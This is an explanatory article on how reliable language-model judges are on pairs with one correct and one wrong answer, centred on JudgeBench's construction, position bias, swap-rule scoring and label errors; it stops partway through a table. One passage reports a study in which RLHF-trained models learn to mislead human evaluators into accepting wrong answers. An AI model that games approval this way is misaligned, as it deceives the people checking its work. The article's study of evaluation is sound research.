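# How reliable language-model judges are when one of two hard answers is right and the other wrong

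## What model judges do and where they are used

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses answers written by a model, often a different one. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss most of what makes an answer good.

Model judges have quickly become more accurate on hard questions with one right answer. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect in each, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the correct one about 51% of the time with a plain prompt. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on the same benchmark, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96%. The 2026 scoring was more lenient, but GPT-4o scored only 67% under it, so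 most of the gain comes from better judges.

### From prompt to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to assess, and C is the context around it, usually a prompt template with the criteria and the required output format. The symbol ⊕ is the designer's chosen way of combining the two. P_LLM is the model, which generates text piece by piece from what comes before, and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula includes no separate step to check the evaluation, which is only as good as the model's understanding of the text it continues.

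In practice a program pastes the question and the answers into the template, sends the result to the model, and searches the reply for a verdict in a fixed format. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example that is short enough to follow in full. Shortened and reworded, the prompt runs like this:

> Compare the two answers below and decide which serves the user better. Weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. Explain briefly, then finish with A, B, or C for a tie.
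>
> Question: Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. What does he pay in total?
>
> Answer A: $115.
>
> Answer B: $295.

GPT-4, acting as the judge, replied that B was correct. It worked through the sum (100 + 90 + 90), gave the total as 295, and ended with the letter B in the required brackets, which a program reading the reply records as a win for B. But the correct total is 280, so both answers are wrong. GPT-4 got 280 when Zheng and colleagues gave it the question on its own. They think the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

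The last step, extracting the verdict from the judge's reply, sometimes fails. One judge that Tan and colleagues tested, a version of the open model Prometheus 2, gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 attempts; its replies included "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". Designers also have to decide which verdicts to allow. Gu and colleagues describe a two-option mode, a three-option mode that adds a tie, and a four-option mode that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". The bookstore pair needed the four-option mode.

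### One answer, two answers, or a known solution

In pairwise judging, a judge sees two answers and picks the better one. This works well when the difference between the answers is small. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely when comparing answers than when scoring them. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since ten models form 45 possible pairs on each question and a hundred form 4,950. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict.

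Scoring a single answer, say from 1 to 10, takes one call per answer and scales easily. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may miss subtle differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Sometimes single-answer scoring is the only option because there is no second answer to compare. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, the judge marks one student's solution against a rubric, with partial credit.

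In either format, a designer can give the judge a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer. The judge then only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge may lack the knowledge, and leaving out the reference can have a large effect. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 model answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, and 20.4% of those answers were correct. Without a reference, the open model Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers, and its verdicts implied an overall accuracy of 48.4%. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 means no better than chance), was 0.087. However, people most want a judge when they have no reference answer.

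### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges, panels and reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with instructions and no extra training. The instructions vary. The simplest prompt in JudgeBench forbids any explanation, while another, from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, has the model write its own answer before it looks for mistakes in the two candidate answers.

A fine-tuned judge is a model trained further on examples of judgments, which come either from people or from a stronger model. JudgeLM, for instance, was trained on verdicts by GPT-4. Fine-tuning can turn a small, cheap model into a usable judge. But Tan and colleagues point out that the training sets rarely contain hard problems, so the extra training does little for the judge's ability to reason.

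A panel combines several judges. Tan and colleagues ran ChatEval with two copies of GPT-4o, one acting as a member of the public and the other as a critic. The two discuss the answers for up to four turns, then score each answer, and their average scores decide the verdict. In a panel, one judge's mistake may cancel another's, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and strong models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. By its estimate, six such judges amount to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding five weaker open models raised that number to 3.8, because their errors overlapped less with the leading judges' errors.

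A reward model takes one answer and returns a number, usually with no explanation. Developers train it on pairs of answers that raters have already ranked, so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. To compare two answers, a program scores each separately and picks the one with the higher score, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result. Tan and colleagues see reward models and judges becoming less distinct, since developers can also train a model on a judge's verdicts.

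### Where people use them

The most visible use is comparing models. On MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, GPT-4 marks each model's 160 answers out of ten and the average becomes the model's score. (GPT-4, marking its own answers among the rest, came out at 8.99, ahead of everyone else.)

A judge can also choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N selection, a developer generates N answers to one question and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but Tan and colleagues note that a weak judge then limits the whole process. Such a judge may fail to pick the right answer even when it is among the candidates.

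In training, a judge's verdicts replace human feedback. Pairwise verdicts are particularly suitable because some training methods work directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives this as a reason for studying the pairwise format. A judge's errors in training become part of what the model learns, whereas errors in evaluation only distort the reported results.

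Companies also use judges to monitor the output of live products. Norman and colleagues count hundreds of documented deployments of this kind, including one at the delivery company DoorDash, which uses judges to evaluate its search results. These judges mostly score without a reference answer, as Qwen3-14B did when it performed so badly on solar cells.

### Agreement with people as the first test

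Early confidence in model judges came largely from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. The study used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to maths. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. The study also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer.

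By this measure GPT-4 looked as good a judge as a person, and rapid adoption followed. But the 85% excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which together account for 484 of 1,343 votes. With those votes included, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% for random voting. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. A hard pair is much more like a close match.

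When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. That may be right, but the numbers would be the same if fluent explanations had persuaded people to change correct votes.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials.

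### Why preference is a poor guide to correctness

Agreement measures how often two raters give the same verdict. It also goes up when both miss the same error. So the 2023 result supports trust in judges on hard questions only if the human raters could tell which answer was right.

The evidence seems to conflict on whether raters care which answer is right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a regression of overall scores on ten types of error gave factual mistakes and inconsistencies much less weight than refusals to answer. Yet *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier work in which a person's judgment of an answer's correctness almost perfectly matched their judgment of its overall quality. The most likely explanation is that raters mean to reward the correct answer but often misjudge which one it is. Some of the near-perfect match may also be a halo effect, since the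 2023 study found that raters struggled to separate individual qualities, such as factuality, from their general impression of an answer.

Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense text and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed factual errors. Better instructions help only to a limited extent. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tell raters to rank correct answers above incorrect ones and to search the internet when unsure. Raters can check a date or a name that way, but not whether one step of a proof follows from the previous one, and crowd workers rarely have the training or time to work that out.

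*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows most clearly that human approval can differ from correctness. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with a reward given only for correct answers or, in programming, only for code that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, many evaluators marked themselves unsure because the models' explanations were unconvincing. With the ordinary, imperfect training reward, approval rose much more, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

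Human votes are more reliable when the raters have some way to check the answers. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and voted again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Both the programmers and the original voters had seen the code run, but a program can run smoothly and still be wrong, so their agreement doesn't prove that the votes were correct.

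Judges that agree with human preferences about equally often can differ widely in how often they pick the correct answer. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, agreement with human votes on MT-Bench ranged from 79% to 85%, while accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84% and 85% on MT-Bench, but 66% and 96% on JudgeBench. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) still describes correlation with human preference as a common measure of a pairwise judge's performance.

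### An order of priorities

Testers who cannot rely on preference need another standard for deciding which answer is better. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and consider style only when both answers pass the first two checks.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so a judge should prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong but does try to answer. When the choice is between "Madrid" and "Barcelona", both replies follow the instruction, so the judge should prefer "Madrid" because it is correct, even if it is curt and the "Barcelona" reply is polished.

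The first step is debatable, because "Barcelona" misinforms the reader, while "1+1=2" only teaches them nothing. This dispute doesn't affect pairs in which both answers seriously attempt the question. A more practical problem is that many judge prompts don't state the order at all. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists accuracy among six unranked considerations. Google's Vertex prompt for question answering, which Tan and colleagues also tested, has criteria for following instructions, staying within any supplied context, completeness and fluency, but none for correctness. When a judge using such a prompt does poorly, the prompt may be part of the reason.

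When both answers attempt the question and only one is correct, the order of priorities means the judge should choose the correct one regardless of style. This is an objective pair, meaning that the right verdict can be established by a check that doesn't depend on taste. A tester can therefore mark the judge right or wrong without asking people which answer they prefer.

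## Building pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer

A pair with one right and one wrong answer is easiest to make from a question with an answer key. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues took existing sets of hard questions, had GPT-4o answer each question several times, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The wrong answers contain mistakes that GPT-4o made on its own, so nobody had to invent any.

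They expected such pairs to be hard to judge. They reasoned that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### From exam question to pair

The questions come from three public collections. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions, each with up to ten options, in 14 subjects such as law, physics and chemistry. LiveBench supplies logic puzzles and problems from maths competitions, and its maintainers add new questions every month so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. LiveCodeBench supplies more than 300 programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

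GPT-4o answered each MMLU-Pro question five times. It was prompted to think step by step, guess if it couldn't work out the answer, and finish by writing its chosen letter five times in a row. For example, one question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw slides to the right. Of the ten options, A to J, the correct one in the answer key is I, the left lateral pterygoid, so a correct response ends in "IIIII".

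Next, a program looked for the last letter that appeared five times in a row and compared it with the answer key. In one attempt, GPT-4o named the left lateral pterygoid as the answer but then wrote "IIIIi", with the last letter in lowercase. The program found no match, so it did not count the answer as correct.

The answer "IIIIi" would have spoiled a pair, because both answers would have picked the right muscle and a judge could have found the "correct" one only by noticing the typo. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second grader, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. It was also a model judge, but it was given the correct option along with the question and the answer, and it checked whether the answer had chosen that option. It accepted "IIIIi". Whenever the two graders disagreed, the researchers discarded the answer. The graders agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 answers to MMLU-Pro questions,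 which leaves about 160 disagreements. The researchers checked these by hand and found that formatting errors had caused them.

Suppose three of the four remaining answers to the jaw question were I and the fourth was D, the right masseter. The researchers would keep the question because it has at least one right and one wrong answer. They would pair one of the I answers with the D answer and label the I answer as better. If all four answers had been I, they would have dropped the question.

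This step eliminates most questions. Tan and colleagues started with 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 from each subject, and GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of them. From those, they randomly drew 11 pairs per subject, so every subject counts equally in the 154 knowledge pairs.

A little arithmetic shows which questions survive. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability p, and its five attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is:

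1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

The chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer to a question is 94% when p, the probability that GPT-4o answers it correctly, is 0.5. It falls to 41% when p is 0.9 and 5% when p is 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a question that GPT-4o gets right only 1% of the time also has a 5% chance. JudgeBench therefore consists of questions that GPT-4o gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. It leaves out most of the easy questions in the source sets, and most of the hardest ones, which GPT-4o nearly always gets wrong.

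The researchers also ran the procedure with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers. Claude's answers were more consistent than GPT-4o's, so only 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions had both a correct and an incorrect answer. The 350 pairs written by GPT-4o make up the main benchmark.

| Category | Source | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
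| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | 350 | 270 |

Tan and colleagues checked whether 350 pairs are enough by enlarging the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770 and testing six judges on both versions. The ranking stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to 4.3 percentage points. A gap of two or three points between judges in one category is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

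### Why one model writes both answers

Pairing right and wrong answers from different models would have made the judges' skill harder to measure, though the pairs would have been simpler to build. A weak model's errors may be easy to spot, and each model has a recognisable style, so a judge could choose by style without checking the answers. Judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves, and a tester would find it hard to separate this preference from skill if the answers came from several models.

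How hard a pair is to judge seems to depend on whether the same model wrote both answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. These judges had much more trouble telling correct from incorrect reasoning when one model had written both answers at similar length and in a similar style than when two different models had written them.

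Using one writer also makes correct and incorrect answers about equally long on average. JudgeBench's correct answers have a mean of 562.29 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and its incorrect answers a mean of 561.16. The two answers in a pair often differ in length, though. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that only 169 of the 350 pairs have answers within about 15% of each other in length. In the other pairs, the correct answer is the longer one half of the time, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would do no better than guessing.

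When a single model writes the answers, the pairs come only from questions on which that model is unreliable. This puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, and the pairs written by Claude let testers measure that disadvantage. Tan and colleagues argue that the bias affects only GPT-4o and that the comparison among all other judges is fair. That is probably too optimistic, since a judge that fails on the same questions as GPT-4o will share some of its disadvantage. The wrong answers also come from a 2024 model, so a judge built in 2026 may find them easier to catch than the mistakes of newer models.

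### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Both graders check only the final answer, so a solution with flawed reasoning can be labeled "correct". *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases in mathematics by how the error goes undetected. A model may find x = −5 when the true value is 5, but still answer correctly because the question asks for the absolute value. It may divide by x without checking that x isn't zero, in a problem where x happens to be 2. Or it may go through some confused steps and then write down the correct value, 1003, without justification.

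Solutions to competition problems have the same kinds of flaw. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function without justifying them and still reaches the right answer. On problems from the AIME, an American school competition, general-purpose models produced such flawed solutions much more often than models specialised in mathematics. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model.

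A model can also get a multiple-choice question right by luck. The MMLU-Pro prompt includes an instruction to guess when stuck, and a blind guess among ten options is right one time in ten. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of JudgeBench's correct answers rest on a guess or on faulty reasoning. When one does, a careful judge might prefer a sound solution with one mistake near the end to a muddled one that reaches the right letter, and JudgeBench would count that verdict as an error. This is fair if the user wants only the letter, but less so if the judge's job is to assess reasoning.

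Programs raise a related problem, because graders check them by running them on test cases, and wrong programs pass when there are too few tests. In *OJBench* (2025), a set of programming-competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem rose. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) cut the estimated rate of wrongly accepted programs in its dataset from 62% to 4% by generating extra tests and removing poorly tested problems.

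Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of the problems at least one such solution failed. Some tests accepted only one output when several were valid. None of these figures comes from LiveCodeBench, so they don't give an error rate for JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, but similar errors could leave a pair with two wrong programs or two right ones.

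### Wrong keys and questions with two answers

The answer key itself may be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found label errors throughout popular benchmarks and revised fifteen of those benchmarks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the older question set from which MMLU-Pro descends, contain errors. In a sample of its virology questions, 57% did. MMLU-Pro should be cleaner, because experts and annotators reportedly reviewed it over several rounds, with language models helping to find errors (*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, 2025).

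Some errors got through anyway. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the verdicts and answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, JudgeBench among them. They looked for items on which stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker models do. Their method comes from the statistics of school testing, where the chance that a model of ability θ gives the labelled answer follows an S-shaped curve:

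P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models match the label less often, which makes the label suspect.

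The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items that were not flagged. Because strong models helped both to flag the items and to check them, the process would miss any error they all share. When Land and Bikel read flagged items themselves, they found several recurring causes, including faulty MMLU-Pro answer keys that later benchmarks had copied unchanged. JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, which make up 44% of its total, all depend on MMLU-Pro keys.

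JudgeBench's filter may raise the share of questions with unreliable answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that selecting images that models fail on also concentrates label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images that reviewers or model judges had flagged as mislabelled. JudgeBench instead keeps questions that GPT-4o gets right in some of its five attempts and wrong in others. If the key is wrong but GPT-4o gives the true answer every time, all five attempts count as wrong and the question is dropped. The filter should therefore mainly concentrate ambiguous questions, where two options are defensible and GPT-4o switches between them.

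A human audit of JudgeBench fits this expectation. Li and colleagues ran two judges on the 350 pairs: GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, and JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. At least one of them disagreed with the label on 84 pairs. A team member, who could use reference works and run code, then examined those 84 pairs and 7 others without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model made a second pass, and an author decided where its verdict differed from the team member's. Of the 91 labels, the humans upheld 66 and overturned 2. For the other 23, they could not say either answer was better, often because both were acceptable.

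Outright labeling errors seem to be rare, and pairs without a clear winner are the bigger problem, especially for the best judges. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label on 24 pairs. The humans upheld the label on 5 of these, overturned it on 2, and found no clear winner on 17. A judge that disagreed with the 2 overturned labels, guessed on the 23 unclear pairs, and got every other pair right would score about 96%. Small differences between judges near that level may be due to luck on the unclear pairs.

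Members of the research team did the audit themselves, and they checked only 7 of the 266 pairs on which both judges agreed with the label. Two of those 7 also had no clear winner, so the real number of unclear pairs could be much higher. The human auditors did agree with the label on all nine coding pairs on which the two judges disagreed.

### Questions that models may have seen

JudgeBench's questions and answer keys are public, so they can end up in the training data of later judges. LiveBench's monthly updates don't prevent this, because JudgeBench uses a fixed selection from 2024. A judge that has memorised a key can pick the right answer without checking either solution, which isn't the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. This possibility doesn't show that memorisation caused any of the later gains.

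Wrong answer keys are useful for detecting leaks. A model that is good at the subject should disagree with a wrong key, so a model that keeps matching wrong keys was probably trained on them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests this as possible evidence of memorisation. Land and Bikel found that a reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the label 78% of the time on items they had identified as mislabelled, against 38% for comparable models. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may have included benchmark items. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on public benchmarks, and its verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right. The result pools several preference benchmarks, so it doesn't show that JudgeBench in particular had leaked.

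### How other benchmarks build their comparisons

LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers. According to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), experts decided which answer in each pair follows the instruction better. In some of the adversarial pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. LLMBar thus tests instruction following, the first priority in the order Tan and colleagues propose, while JudgeBench concentrates on the second, correctness.

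RewardBench pools older datasets on chat, safety and reasoning, including LLMBar, so its labels come from different sources. Its reasoning part resembles JudgeBench, pairing correct with incorrect maths solutions and correct with buggy programs, but the best model that Tan and colleagues cite already scored 97% on it. They suspect that the test data leaked into training, since developers often train reward models on the maths data RewardBench uses. The pairs may also be easier. Li and colleagues note that the bugs are visible in the code, so a judge doesn't have to trace what the program does.

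RewardBench 2 makes a guess less likely to succeed by adding more wrong answers. It has about 1,870 prompts in six subsets, including factuality, maths and safety, and a reward model normally has to choose among four answers. As *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) explains, the model succeeds only if it scores the correct answer above all the wrong ones. Both RewardBench versions cover a wider range of tasks than JudgeBench, whose method works only where a program can grade the answers.

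## Scoring the verdicts and setting the chance level

Many judges change their verdict on an objective pair when the two answers swap positions, which complicates scoring. Testers handle this in different ways, and their choice affects both a judge's score and the score expected from random guessing.

### Position bias

In the jaw-muscle pair, one answer names the left lateral pterygoid (correct) and the other the right masseter. A tester shows the correct answer as A, and the judge picks A. The tester then swaps the answers, and the judge picks A again, which is now the masseter. The judge was right once and wrong once because it picked the answer labeled A regardless of which muscle that answer named.

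Position bias is a judge's overall tendency to favour one position. Norman and colleagues measure it by showing every pair in both orders and calculating

|P(A wins) − 0.5|

Each answer appears once as A and once as B, so a judge with no position bias picks A exactly half the time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses a different answer when the order is swapped. A judge can have a high flip rate and no position bias if it picks A in both orders on some pairs and B in both orders on equally many others.

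Tan and colleagues ran two fine-tuned judges from the developer Skywork on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The version with 8 billion parameters contradicted itself on 18.86% of pairs and the 70-billion version on 18.29%. The smaller judge picked the first answer 346 times and the second 354 times, while the larger one picked the first 390 times and the second 310 times. These counts imply that the larger judge chose whichever answer came first on 52 of its 64 contradictory pairs and whichever came second on the other 12. For the smaller judge, the split was 31 to 35. The larger judge's contradictions therefore come mostly from favouring the first answer, while the smaller judge's have no clear direction.

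*Judging the Judges* (2025) analyzes more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges and rules out random chance as the explanation for position bias. The bias varied by judge and task. It depended only weakly on the length of the texts in the prompt but strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. This is a concern for tests like JudgeBench, where one model wrote both answers and the mistake can be hard to find.

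Running a judge several times with the answers in the same order won't reveal whether it favours one position. Norman and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated a test on MT-Bench (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it favoured one position about 69% of the time.

### The swap rule

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and combine the two verdicts into one. Some judges may call a tie, even though no pair in JudgeBench is meant to be one, so the rule for combining verdicts has to cover ties.

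| Verdicts in the two orders | Combined result |
|---|---|
| Right and right | Correct |
| Right and tie | Correct |
| Right and wrong | Incorrect |
| Tie and tie | Incorrect |
| Wrong and tie | Incorrect |
| Wrong and wrong | Incorrect |

A contradiction counts as a full error, the same as choosing the wrong answer twice. Tan and colleagues reason that a judge that contradicts itself, or calls a tie both times, is either guessing or can't reliably tell the answers apart. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to find judges whose verdicts people can trust, but it combines two different failures in the final score, since a judge that can't decide is less harmful than one that is consistently wrong.

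Other testers use a slightly stricter version. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing in both orders as standard practice and defines "consistent accuracy" as

Acc = (1/|P|) · Σ 1[V̂(x) = V\*(x) and V̂(x̄) = V\*(x̄)]

P is the set of pairs, x is a pair in one order, and x̄ is the same pair in the other order. V̂ is the judge's verdict, V\* is the right verdict, and 1[…] equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this formula gives no credit for one right verdict and one tie, whereas Tan and colleagues count that combination as correct. The two rules give the same score to any judge that can't call ties.

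Testers can save computation by shuffling the answers at random and showing each pair once. The evaluation toolkit documented by ModelScope can run JudgeBench with optional shuffling. Shuffling stops a judge from gaining by always picking the same position, but showing each pair only once can't reveal which verdicts would have changed if the answers were swapped. Two published JudgeBench scores may therefore differ only because the testers used different rules.

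### What a judge would score without any information

Single-order scoring counts each showing separately. A judge that guesses gets half its verdicts right under this scoring, provided that it never calls a tie and the correct answer comes first half the time. The swap rule has no single chance level, because a guessing judge's score depends on how it guesses.

The judge needs to be right at both showings of a pair. If it flips a fair coin each time, it is right twice on 25% of pairs (½ × ½), wrong twice on another 25%, and contradicts itself on the remaining 50%.

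A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other on every pair, so it scores 0%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q each time scores q(1 − q), which is 25% when q is 0.5 and 9% when q is 0.9.

Suppose the judge has a stable preference unrelated to correctness, such as for the answer with more commas. It picks the same answer in both orders, and that answer is correct half the time, so the judge scores 50%.

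| Judge with no information about correctness | Single-order accuracy | Score under the swap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin at each showing | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Has a stable preference unrelated to correctness | 50% | 50% |

Ties complicate the calculation. If a guessing judge calls a tie with probability t and otherwise flips a coin, its expected score under Tan and colleagues' rule is

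(1 − t)(1 + 3t) / 4

A judge that guesses at random scores 25% if it never declares a tie, and its score peaks at 33% when it chooses A, B or a tie equally often. Declaring some ties raises the score at first because one right verdict still counts as correct when the other is a tie. Under the stricter rule, which requires both verdicts to be right, a judge that chooses equally among the three options would score 11%.

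Requiring repeated success is a familiar way to catch guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates the effect for exam questions. If one guess succeeds with probability r, M independent guesses all succeed with probability r^M. For ten attempts at a question with five options, that is about one in ten million. The coin-flipping judge's 25% comes from the same formula, with r = ½ and M = 2. But a judge with a stable preference makes the same guess every time, so its guesses are not independent, and showing it the pair again, in either order, does not reveal that it is guessing.

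The 50% in the table is also the highest score that a judge with no information can expect under the swap rule. Such a judge can't tell which answer is correct, so it should favour the wrong answer as often as the right one, and the right one should win at most half the pairs. A score well above 50% is therefore good evidence that a judge can detect correctness, but a score below 50% doesn't show that it can't.

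The chance level also shifts for the consistency rate, the share of pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. *mimeo* (2026) warns that testers can't compare the rate with 50% when ties are allowed. A judge that guesses at random but calls a tie 80% of the time agrees with itself on about 66% of pairs, and one that always calls a tie does so on all of them.

### Why some judges score far below 50%

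Tan and colleagues compare all their judges with a baseline of 50%, and most of the fine-tuned judges score below it. They point to ties, unusable replies and contradictions as reasons, so the low scores don't mean that those judges prefer wrong answers. Their counts can be used to measure how much each reason matters.

PandaLM, a small judge trained on human preferences, scored 13.14%. It chose an answer in only 159 of its 700 verdicts, while 479 were ties and 62 were unusable. A pair can count as correct only if the judge chose an answer in at least one of its verdicts, so PandaLM couldn't have scored above 45% even if all 159 choices had been right. A judge that made the same mix of choices at random would have scored about 17%, so PandaLM's score shows no sign that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

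Part of the reason is that PandaLM can process only 2,048 tokens at once. Many pairs are longer, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of the answers to keep the final results. PandaLM therefore often had to judge a conclusion without all the reasoning behind it. JudgeLM had the same limit, and its smallest version scored 25.14%, roughly what coin flips would give.

The open model Mistral-7B failed differently with each of two prompts. With the plain prompt, it picked the first answer in 624 of 700 showings and scored 7.43%. It could have picked the second answer in only the other 76 showings, so at most 76 of the 350 pairs could have had the same winner in both orders. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer at the same rate would score about 10%. With the Arena-Hard prompt, which allows ties, Mistral-7B called a tie in 618 of 700 showings and scored 6.57%.

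Single-order scoring would have made the first of these failures much harder to see, because a judge that nearly always picks the first answer still gets close to half its verdicts right when testers show both orders. This judge's score of 7.43% under the swap rule is a more useful warning, but the score alone doesn't show whether the judge is biased, undecided or consistently wrong.

### Separating errors from contradictions

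The score, the contradictions and the errors are easiest to separate for a judge that never ties and always gives a usable verdict. Skywork's 70B judge meets both conditions, and Tan and colleagues report that it was right on 57.43% of pairs and contradicted itself on 18.29%. In whole pairs:

| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 201 | 57.43% |
| Contradictory | 64 | 18.29% |
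| Wrong in both orders | 85 | 24.29% |

The judge gave a consistent verdict on 286 pairs, and 201 of those verdicts (70.3%) were right. Across all 700 showings, it was right 2 × 201 + 64 = 466 times, a single-order accuracy of 66.6%. Tan and colleagues don't give these two percentages, which are calculated here from their tables.

A judge with no information about correctness would have got about 143 of the 286 consistent pairs right, give or take 17. Skywork's judge got 201 right and 85 wrong, so it clearly detects something about correctness. This comparison is more informative than checking whether 57.43% is above 50%, because it works however often a judge contradicts itself.

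The same arithmetic applies to any judge without ties:

single-order accuracy = score under the swap rule + ½ × share of contradictory pairs

A contradictory pair contributes half because exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published enough figures in *JudgePanel* to check this. They trained a compact judge to imitate a panel discussion and compared it with other judges on 620 JudgeBench pairs, which matches the combined number of GPT-4o and Claude pairs. They report ordinary accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, and the share with consistent verdicts.

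| Judge | Right in both orders | Contradictory | Accuracy from the formula | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
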